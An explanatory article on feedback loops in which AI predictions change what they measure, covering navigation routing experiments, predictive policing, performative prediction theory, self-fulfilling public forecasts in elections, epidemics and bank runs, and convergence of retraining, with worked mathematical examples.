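# AI systems that change what they measure: feedback between perception, prediction, action and planetary conditions

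## What the perception, prediction and action loop is

Many AI systems measure part of the world, predict what will happen there, and then act on the prediction or pass it to people who act. If the action changes what the system measures, the system's output affects its later input, forming a feedback loop. Such loops already exist in navigation apps, video recommendation, lending and automated trading. Trading programs reacting to one another's orders played a part in the American stock market crash of May 2010. AI systems that control the climate exist only in simulations and proposals. Researchers study these loops because a system inside one is harder to test and correct than one that only observes, and they disagree about whether the largest loops could lead to catastrophe.

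### Once round the loop with a navigation app

Lau (2020), a product manager at Google, describes the steps in *Google Maps 101*. The phones of people who are navigating send in their locations, which together give the current speed on each road. Google combines this with a record of past traffic. Cars on the 280 freeway in Northern California, for example, typically move at 65 miles per hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. A machine-learning model uses both sources to predict conditions 10, 20 or 50 minutes ahead. If it predicts heavy traffic, the app looks for a quieter route. Some drivers take that route, which adds some traffic there and reduces it on the first road, and the phones on both roads then report new speeds.

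Google has tested whether its route advice noticeably changes traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. Google Maps alternated by day between its usual algorithm and a version that steered trips away from about 100 congested road segments per city whenever a route of similar duration existed. Fewer than 2% of observed trips received different advice, but this was enough to change the speeds that Google Maps measures. Driving speeds rose by around 2% at the median on the targeted segments, and by around 0.35% across all the segments that gained or lost traffic. The effects are small and Google was testing its own product, but alternating the two versions by day makes this a proper experiment.

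A system is a closed loop when its later actions depend on the observed results of its earlier ones, and an open loop when they don't. A lawn sprinkler on a timer, which runs even in the rain, is an open loop. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) apply this distinction to machine learning in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. The chain from measured features to prediction to decision is open if each stage affects only the next, and closed if the decision also affects an earlier stage.

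The same software can operate in an open or a closed loop. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using real route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other services, and raised the share of drivers following them from zero to 100%. Under heavy traffic, full adoption cut the number of road segments in use by 4 to 14%, depending on the city and the service. In Rome, four of the six services pushed carbon dioxide emissions above the no-adoption level once enough drivers used them. The researchers requested routes for future dates so that the services would rely on typical traffic, which meant the simulated jams could not affect the recommendations. The study therefore measured the effect of shared advice in an open loop. A live service would receive data on the jams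 and route drivers around them, which might spread the traffic out again or make it shift back and forth between roads.

Feedback that enlarges a disturbance is amplifying, and feedback that shrinks it is damping. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but the terms do not mean good and bad. Route guidance is damping by design, since a crowded road gets fewer recommendations. Video recommendation can be amplifying. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. Gain is how strongly a loop responds to a given deviation. For a navigation app, it would be how many drivers change course when one road runs five minutes slow. Delay is the time between a change in the world and the system's response to it.

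In machine learning, distribution shift is a change in the statistical pattern of the data a model meets, compared with the data it was trained on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes shifts with outside causes from shifts caused by the model's own deployment. The lockdowns of early 2020 were an outside cause. Lau recounts that worldwide traffic fell by up to half, and that Google responded by giving priority to traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks. When a side street fills up because an app recommends it, the app's model has caused the shift. Favouring recent data also helps the model catch up with this new traffic, but that data now includes the app's influence and doesn't show which part of the traffic the app caused.

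Performativity is the causal influence of a prediction on the thing predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into the mathematics of machine learning. It points out that when developers ignore performativity, it appears as distribution shift, which they routinely treat by retraining the model on newer data. A performative prediction can make itself true or false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a traffic forecast can make itself false, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it.

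### Three routes back to the input

A system can change its own input when people react to its predictions, when it acts directly, or when it selects what gets recorded.

Drivers reacting to a forecast are an everyday example of the first. Fybish and Susnjak's running examples are more serious and come from hospitals. In one, a model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge. Staff respond by arranging follow-up care, which keeps the patient well and makes the prediction wrong. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies as predicted.

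The recipients of a prediction can also be software. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents, all running on the same GPT model, chose between two identical roads each day. When a broadcast named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes, compared with 60 for a perfectly even split. When the broadcast also warned that many drivers would see the same information and might congest that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one. The warning therefore kept the named road nearly empty, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. Human groups given the same tip and warning stayed near an even split, so the effect depends on how alike the recipients are as well as on the message.

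A system that acts directly can change what it measures without anyone responding to its predictions. A thermostat switches on a boiler and then measures the warmer room, and a trading program's order moves the price it will read next. Pagan and colleagues give a slower example from lending. A lender's model rates an applicant as risky, so the lender grants the loan at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The loop closes if the lender then trains the next model on that default.

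Recording can change the data about the world while the world itself stays the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple mathematical model of police patrols. One officer covers two regions and visits one each day, chosen at random with odds set by the crimes logged in each so far. The officer finds crime at the region's true rate, which is a generous assumption, and adds it to the log. Nothing is logged for the other region. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, a split in proportion to crime would send the officer to the second region about 52% of the time, but in the long run the model sends the officer there every time. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the initial counts and on luck, and further patrolling never shows that the regions are the same. Including crimes that residents report weakens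 the effect but doesn't remove it.

Pagan and colleagues give a finer classification, with five kinds of loop according to what the decision changes: who turns up to be judged, what those people are like, their measured features, their outcomes, or the data used to train the next model. They don't count retraining as a loop if the new data doesn't depend on the system's decisions, even though the model changes over time.

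One system can affect its own measurements in several ways at once. A navigation app measures traffic using the phones of people on the road, so advice that sends drivers away from a street should also reduce the amount of data the app gets about it.

### What delay does to a correction

A damping loop can still go wrong if it responds to old information. Let $x$ be an error, for instance the surplus of cars on one of two roads compared with an even split. A controller, meaning a rule or program that adjusts an action to bring a measured quantity to a target, corrects the error at each step by $k$ times its measured value. Here $k$ is the gain. With a fresh measurement,

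$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_t = (1-k)\,x_t .$$

Every step multiplies the error by $1-k$. The error shrinks toward zero for any $k$ between 0 and 2, because the factor then lies between −1 and 1. When $k$ is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots, but by less than the one before.

Now let the measurement be one step old:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1} .$$

The controller is correcting an error that has since changed. When $k$ is above ¼, the error oscillates around zero, and the size of the oscillations changes by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ per step. They shrink if $k$ is below 1, repeat forever if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1. The table uses $k = 1.2$ in both cases and starts with an error of 1 that was also 1 at the previous step.

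| Step | Error, fresh measurement | Error, measurement one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −1.01 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −2.55 |

Both columns use the same rule and gain. When the measurement is two steps old, the limit on $k$ drops to about 0.62. For a delay of $\tau$ steps, the limit is $2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4\tau+2}\right)$, which *PipeMare* (2019) derives for training neural networks with corrections that arrive late. When the delay is long, doubling it roughly halves the limit.

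Something close to this happened when Ezaki and colleagues ran their road game without any broadcast, so each agent had only its own recent travel times. In one run the agents started with 21 on one road and 29 on the other, then moved to 29 and 21. All 29 on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which made the split 2 to 48. Across the runs, almost every agent changed roads every morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes. Delay alone does not explain the swings, because a standard learning model stayed close to balance under the same conditions. Its simulated drivers favour the faster road only probabilistically, whereas the agents shared a habit of switching after a slow day, which gave their population a far higher gain.

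*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models a continuous stream of cars choosing between two roads using outdated travel times. Below a critical delay, an initial imbalance between the roads fades away. Above it, the swings grow until one road is so full that fewer cars leave than enter. New arrivals then take the other road and jam it too. In the model, congestion can be prevented by withholding the information from some drivers, which lowers the gain, or by reporting travel times averaged over a longer period. Averaging is counterproductive when the information was already nearly up to date, because it brings in older data. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) also finds oscillating congestion in theory, and proposes stabilising it by regulating how fast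 travellers react. The growing swings in both papers occur in traffic models, and neither paper establishes how often they occur on real roads.

### Two meanings of feedback

Climate scientists use "feedback" for processes inside the climate. When warming melts ice, the darker surface absorbs more sunlight, which amplifies the warming. A warmer Earth also radiates more heat to space, which damps the warming. Neither process involves measurement or a target. In engineering, feedback means measuring a system's output and using the measurement to adjust its input. *Climate Science and Control Engineering* (Elsherif and Taha, 2025) compares the two usages and explains that an engineer would treat a climate scientist's feedback as part of the behaviour of the system being controlled.

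Open and closed loops are easy to confuse. Elsherif and Taha themselves call a simple climate model "closed-loop" once it includes an input for reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. But their illustrative simulation applies a fixed increase in the planet's reflectivity, which is an open loop under the engineering definition. The loop would close only if someone adjusted the particles in response to the resulting temperatures.

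### The safety concern and an objection from industry

The safety concern raised on the discussion forum LessWrong is that a closed-loop system can keep pursuing its target with no human revising the plan, because it observes how well its actions worked and adjusts them. An open-loop system may carry out a plan very well, but it cannot revise the plan in light of the results. Someone has to step in to improve the plan, and can then judge what the system ought to be doing. Proponents of this view want to restrict AI that modifies its own behaviour outside a training process with a human in it. They expect a modest benefit, perhaps 20% more safety, and concede that in practice no physical system is perfectly open-loop.

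The loop can also preserve errors. A system might check facts by searching for sources and then train on what it finds. If it accepts a falsehood, it may filter out the true statements that contradict it. The next version would then learn from data that includes the falsehood but not those statements.

Jordan Reynolds objected in the same discussion that industry has run closed loops for decades. Advanced manufacturing plants have used them with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and large heating systems depend on them. Engineers keep these systems safe by setting upper and lower limits on each adjustment and on how fast it can change. Reynolds also wanted a narrower definition, in which a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the output against some objective is fed back as input. A chatbot that only rereads its own earlier text would not qualify.

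This is only one commenter's argument, but it is a strong reason not to restrict all closed loops, since such a rule would cover much ordinary machinery. It is less reassuring about systems that act on traffic, markets or public opinion. Plant engineers can set a safe limit because they know which quantity to restrict and roughly how long the process takes to respond. In the worked example, a gain of 1.2 was harmless with fresh measurements but failed badly with measurements one step old, so anyone choosing a limit has to know the delay first.

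## Public forecasts that change the outcome

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible. He had studied the Harvard Economic Service, which forecast business conditions from a set of curves, and he thought an economy was too complex to follow such regular patterns. His deeper objection was that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes trying to outguess Professor Moriarty while each knows the other is doing the same. Adding more people only lengthens the chain of guesses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that he applied this argument to social events and treated natural events differently.

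Suppose a forecaster announces that wheat will be expensive next autumn. Farmers plant more of it and the price falls. A forecaster who expects this can announce a low price, but then farmers plant little wheat and the price ends up higher than announced. A forecast somewhere in between might come true even though everyone has heard it.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, proved that such a forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can change events. Let $p$ be the published forecast and $R(p)$ the outcome after people have reacted to it, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if

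$$p = R(p).$$

Mathematicians call such a $p$ a fixed point. The theorem guarantees at least one if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof uses the gap between outcome and forecast, $R(p) - p$. The outcome is always between 0 and 1, so the gap is positive or zero when the forecaster publishes 0, and negative or zero when the forecaster publishes 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the gap changes without jumping, so it must be zero at some forecast, and that forecast equals the outcome.

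In a hypothetical town, 60% of people would catch flu this winter if nobody expected an outbreak. For every 10 percentage points in the published forecast, enough people take precautions to lower the infection rate by 5 points. A forecast of $p$ therefore leads to an infection rate of $R(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$. If the health department publishes its private estimate of 60%, only 30% of people fall ill and the forecast looks badly wrong. A published forecast of 40% would be exactly right, because precautions would bring the infection rate down to 40%.

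Publishing a forecast of 60% would prevent more illness than publishing the accurate one. Another tenth of the town would stay well, but the actual rate would be only half the forecast. A department that cares more about health than its record might choose the alarming number. If residents noticed the habit, they would start to discount its forecasts, which would change $R$.

### What the forecaster has to know

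The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find it, a forecaster must know the whole function $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast. A town that half believes its health department has a different fixed point from one that trusts it completely.

An obvious shortcut is to publish last winter's result as this winter's forecast. The table shows what happens in the first town and in a second town that reacts more strongly, with $R(p) = 0.9 - 1.25p$ and a floor at zero. Both towns have their fixed point at 40% and start with a forecast of 60%, and each winter's epidemic is independent of the last.

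| Winter | First town: forecast | First town: infected | Second town: forecast | Second town: infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 15% | 71% |
| 3 | 45% | 38% | 71% | 1% |
| 4 | 38% | 41% | 1% | 89% |
| 5 | 41% | 39% | 89% | 0% |

The first town converges to its fixed point. The second ends up alternating between no epidemic and 90% infected, with every forecast badly wrong, although a forecast at the fixed point would have been correct. The slope of $R$ acts like the gain of a controller. Each year it multiplies the distance from the fixed point by −0.5 in the first town and by −1.25 in the second, until infections there reach zero.

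*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that when a forecaster knows only roughly how people will react, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is biased. Suppose the first town is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to react twice as strongly as before. A forecast of 40% is right on average, because infections come out at either 60% or 20%. A forecast of 36% leads to 60% or 24%, an average of 42%, so it is six points too low on average. Yet its mean squared error is a tenth smaller, because a lower forecast provokes a smaller reaction, which makes the outcome less uncertain.

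People usually grade forecasters by checking that their errors average out to zero and don't correlate with anything the forecasters knew beforehand. When a forecast changes the outcome, even the best possible forecaster can fail both tests.

### When the response jumps

The theorem's main assumption is continuity, and the sociologist Richard Henshel doubted that people's real reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites his conclusion that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Reactions can jump when people follow the same rule. Suppose every driver avoids a road if the published chance of a jam is at least 50%, and takes it otherwise. No published forecast can then be correct, because drivers fill the road if the forecast is below 50% and leave it empty if it is higher or exactly 50%. The software agents in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment came close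 to this behavior when nearly all of them avoided the same road.

Large populations smooth out some of these jumps because people have different thresholds, but there can be other reasons why no correct public prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole exchange economy and found that even if the economy is well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

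Forecasters can get around the jump by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, requires only that forecasts be calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, including within the groups of people and ranges of forecast chosen for checking. The method starts with an existing algorithm designed for a game in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The algorithm's total calibration error grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The forecaster runs it on real people for $n$ rounds, keeps every forecasting rule it produces, and then picks one of those rules at random for each new forecast.

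Perdomo proves that this works however abruptly people react, provided outcomes stay within a bounded range and the forecast changes only the outcomes, not the characteristics it relies on. With the better algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as fast as in ordinary statistics. The forecaster does not need to know $R$. This result answers Morgenstern more practically than the 1954 theorem does.

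On the road with the 50% rule, however, the forecasts would hover just above and below 50%, and the road would jam on about half of the days. Someone who treats 49.9% and 50.1% as the same forecast would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated, but couldn't use them to tell which days the road will jam.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass every calibration test, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest error of any available forecaster. This can happen when an event's probability equals whatever forecast is published. Publishing 50% is then perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing a coin toss, while publishing 0% or 100% is also perfectly calibrated and is always right.

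### When several forecasts would come true

In that last example every number is a fixed point. A more realistic case is a bank run, where depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to. Let $p$ be the published forecast of the share who will withdraw, and let

$$R(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3 .$$

A forecast that 40% of depositors will withdraw leads 35% to do so, and a forecast of 60% leads 65% to withdraw. Only forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% come true exactly. The 50% forecast is unstable because, if depositors keep reacting to each new result, any figure above 50% rises toward 100% and any figure below it falls toward zero.

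Accuracy alone can't tell the forecaster whether to publish 0% or 100%. Both are correct, and the choice decides whether the bank survives.

Whether a public forecast defeats or fulfils itself depends on how its audience reacts. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, so a forecast tends to defeat itself, while depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a forecast tends to fulfil itself. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public prediction is possible even if a correct private one is not. A forecaster with no idea what would have happened otherwise can still be proved right by announcing a prediction. People in this model correct their expectations after each mistake, and with enough hermits the forecaster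 no longer needs to know how far the public believes the forecast.

Economists found the same ambiguity when they built models in which people forecast the economy correctly. The equations often allowed more than one set of correct expectations and gave no basis for choosing among them. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) traces this ambiguity to Grunberg and Modigliani's fixed points and dates its discovery in models with significant dynamics to the late 1970s.

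*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of using AI systems as predictors, gives the example of a model that forecasts share prices. If its users trade on the forecast, a predicted fall can cause a sell-off that makes the prediction true. Each investor who believes the forecast gains by selling before the others, so a bad outcome can happen even when everyone foresees it. The example is hypothetical and assumes that the model has enough users to move the price. Whether training would push a model to choose among such outcomes depends on how its developers reward accuracy.

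### Election forecasts and turnout

Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast might draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. A newer worry is that forecasts reduce turnout. News organisations increasingly publish a candidate's chance of winning, which looks far more decisive than an expected share of the vote. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) illustrates the difference with a candidate forecast to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points. This would traditionally be called a statistical dead heat, but it implies an 84% chance of winning the popular vote.

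In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people read election forecasts by showing 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race, as a vote share, a chance of winning, or both. People who read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5%. People who saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Nearly 9% of those who saw only the chance of winning gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share, which suggests they confused the two.

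About 93% of respondents in every condition said they would vote, so the survey could hardly detect an effect on turnout. Because people can easily say they will vote without doing so, the researchers built a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them in teams for five rounds. A vote cost $1 and improved the team's chances, and each member gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a randomly generated projected vote share and chance of winning. Moving the chance of winning 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and moving it 40 points away lowered voting by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

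Lower turnout doesn't change who wins if both sides lose voters at the same rate. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that teams ahead and teams behind reacted differently. They argue that the effect was uneven in the 2016 presidential election, because the websites publishing forecasts had left-leaning audiences and most of the forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2% of the vote, so a small difference in turnout between the two sides would have been enough to change the result there. Their account is plausible, but nobody measured how many Clinton supporters stayed at home because of a forecast.

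By contrast, field experiments on real elections have not found that close polls raise turnout. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed voters in 13 states either the closest or the most one-sided poll before the 2010 elections for governor, then checked official records to see who had voted. The close poll made people think the race was closer but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. That experiment was too small to exclude a modest effect, so in 2014 the researchers sent similar information by postcard to about 80,000 households. The results rule out a close poll raising turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points compared with a one-sided one.

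The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Polls report vote shares, and vote shares had no detectable effect in the game either. Westwood and colleagues also object that nobody can verify whether people read a postcard. The 2010 experiment is harder to reconcile with their theory that forecasts reduce turnout by making a race look settled, because people's beliefs about the race changed but their behaviour didn't.

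Exit polls may affect turnout more than earlier forecasts do. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that found exit polls from the mainland lowered turnout by 12 points in French overseas territories that voted after the polls were released. An exit poll released before voting ends removes nearly all doubt about the winner, which few forecasts made weeks earlier can do.

Nate Silver, whose site FiveThirtyEight published some of the best-known forecasts, said that the experiment in *Projecting Confidence* showed people to be underconfident and that the paper shouldn't have been published. Gelman saw no evidence of underconfidence, but the survey does contain some. Participants who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at about 70% on average, though they still expected a landslide. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that the format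 distorts people's expectations but found no significant effect on their intention to vote. Gelman said that this result, from only 198 people, was too noisy to settle anything. Urminsky replied that the effect was still not significant when four studies with a total of 854 people were combined. He also noted that the distortion is smallest in close races, where a few missing votes could matter. Gelman remained undecided about whether forecasts can swing an election. That seems right, though their effect on what people expect is well established.

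Forecasts can also move markets while votes are still being counted. On election night in November 2018, FiveThirtyEight's automated forecast misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought the jump was unlikely to be noise, because little else was happening and the only market open was in London, where it was one in the morning. But traders could see the same partial counts, so some may have made the same mistake independently. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its program to wait for news organisations to project winners.

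### Epidemics and traffic

The problem in the flu example also arises with real epidemic forecasts, on a far larger scale. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The British government announced a lockdown a week later, and deaths in the first wave stayed far below the projection.

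The figure was conditional on no control measures and no change in people's behaviour. That condition never held, so the observed deaths can neither refute nor confirm the projection. Stating the condition was still a sensible response to Morgenstern's problem, because it amounts to publishing a private prediction with a warning that the public will probably make it irrelevant. It is also unclear how much the projection itself contributed, since hospital admissions were already rising and other European countries had already locked down.

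Traffic allows cleaner tests, because a company can switch its advice on and off. When Google did so in Arora and Kreidieh's experiment, driving speeds changed measurably, but each driver received an individual route rather than a public forecast. Ezaki and colleagues' road game is closer to Morgenstern's case, since everyone heard the same announcement. AI agents and people reacted to it very differently, so in the 1954 theorem's terms, the same message had a different $R$ for each audience. A traffic service that had learned how human drivers respond to its forecasts would therefore have to learn again if software began choosing the routes.

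### Storms

A hurricane's path doesn't depend on what anyone publishes about it, so $R$ is a flat line and the private prediction is its only fixed point. Forecasters can therefore grade their predictions, and measure AI's progress, directly against the path the storm takes. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. According to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), through 6 September of the 2026 season the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

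The deaths and damage a hurricane causes depend on the forecast. In September 2005, Hurricane Rita appeared to be heading for the Houston area, and more than two million people left the Texas coast. The storm came ashore farther east, near the Louisiana border. During the evacuation, 23 people from a nursing home died when their bus caught fire. Evacuation prevents some deaths from flooding but causes others on the road, so a forecast of the death toll would have to account for the effect of the warnings issued with it.

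Better predictions of a storm's path should reduce the number of people who evacuate unnecessarily. How many lives they save depends on whether people in danger believe the warning and can get out, and path accuracy scores measure neither. Over decades, climate forecasts even affect the weather itself through the policies they shape, as Perdomo notes.

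## Models retrained on data they have influenced

If a video platform prominently displays the videos its model predicts visitors will like, it will later train a new model on clicks that the old model helped produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, and showed that this model may not be the best one available. Retraining can also lose information about the world if the model determines where people collect data or generates part of the next training set.

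### From a model to the data it produces

The 1954 theorem dealt with a single published number. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, using many parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and call $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution map. A new model can change outcomes, as when a high interest rate causes a default. It can also change its own inputs, as when applicants close credit accounts to improve their scores.

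A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ gives the model's error on one record $z$. Performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

In ordinary machine learning the data distribution is fixed, so $\theta$ appears only in the loss. Here $\theta$ also appears in the distribution, so a developer can lower the risk by fitting the data better or by changing the data.

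A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining on the latest batch of data can be written as a rule. If $\theta_t$ is the model in use in round $t$, the next one is

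$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is stable if this rule leaves it unchanged. Publishing last winter's flu figure as this winter's forecast was a simple example of the rule.

### When retraining converges

The theorem uses three constants:

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The measure for distributions is the earth mover's distance: if each distribution were a pile of sand, it would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.
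- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large $\gamma$ means that the error rises steeply on either side of the best fit. Mathematicians call a loss with $\gamma$ above zero strongly convex.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. A loss with such a limit is smooth.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

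The proof compares two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining produces from the data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. On the data $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$, the average loss has its minimum at $G(\theta')$, so its slope there is zero. Now replace the data with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, so the slope at the same point can grow to at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. But the minimum is now at $G(\theta)$, and the curvature makes the slope at any point at least $\gamma$ times the distance to the minimum. Therefore

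$$\gamma\,\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert \le \beta\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert .$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When this factor is below 1, the distance to the stable model shrinks in every round.

For a forecast of a single number scored by squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$, meaning that the outcome must move by less than the forecast does. This condition holds in the first flu town, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, but fails in the second, where $\varepsilon$ is 1.25 and the forecasts swung between extremes.

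Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. Their example without strong convexity uses the loss $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and an outcome $y=\varepsilon\theta$. If the current model is positive, so is the outcome, and the best fit is −1. That makes the outcome negative, so the next best fit is 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Without smoothness, a slight change in the data can move the best fit a long way. If $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$, the curvature may no longer offset the shift in the data, and successive models can stop getting closer together.

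There may be no stable model if a small change in the prediction can make the data jump. For example, if every driver avoids a road once the predicted chance of a jam reaches 50%, and the road jams otherwise, retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0% and 100%. The optimal prediction is 50%, although it is always off by 50 percentage points.

Developers have only a sample from the data distribution. With large enough samples, retraining still gets close to the stable model and stays there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a developer can choose how often to release an update. Releasing after every new record works well if the model has little influence on its data, but if the influence is strong, it is faster to collect more data before each release.

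Nobody seems to have measured a distribution map in the real world. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues knew of no study that had deployed a series of models and recorded the distribution each one produced when they surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Such a study would be expensive, could be unethical, and would cover only the models deployed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used real credit records in their experiment but simulated the applicants' reactions. It is unknown how often real systems meet the theorem's conditions.

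### A stable model that is not the best one

Suppose the video platform predicts a single probability $\theta$ that a visitor will click. The platform gives the video a better position when the prediction is higher, so visitors click with probability $0.3+0.3\theta$. It evaluates its predictions by squared error.

The best fit to a batch of clicks is the click rate in that batch. If the platform starts with $\theta=0$, retraining gives 0.3, then 0.39, 0.417 and 0.425, and $\theta$ settles at $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.429. Because $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to that value.

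To find the optimum, let $p=0.3+0.3\theta$ be the click rate. The performative risk has two parts:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = p(1-p) + (p-\theta)^2 = 0.3 - 0.3\theta + 0.4\theta^2 .$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the error that remains even if the platform knows the click rate exactly. It is largest when visitors click half the time. The term $(p-\theta)^2$ is the error added by miscalibration, the gap between the prediction and the actual click rate. The total is lowest at $\theta=0.375$.

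| Prediction | Click rate | Unpredictability | Miscalibration | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.3900 | 0.23790 | 0.00810 | 0.24600 |
| 0.375 (optimal) | 0.4125 | 0.24234 | 0.00141 | 0.24375 |
| 0.429 (stable) | 0.4286 | 0.24490 | 0 | 0.24490 |
| 0.500 | 0.4500 | 0.24750 | 0.00250 | 0.25000 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, whereas the optimal one predicts too few clicks. Underpredicting adds 0.0014 to the error, but it also moves the click rate further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict and lowers the error by 0.0026.

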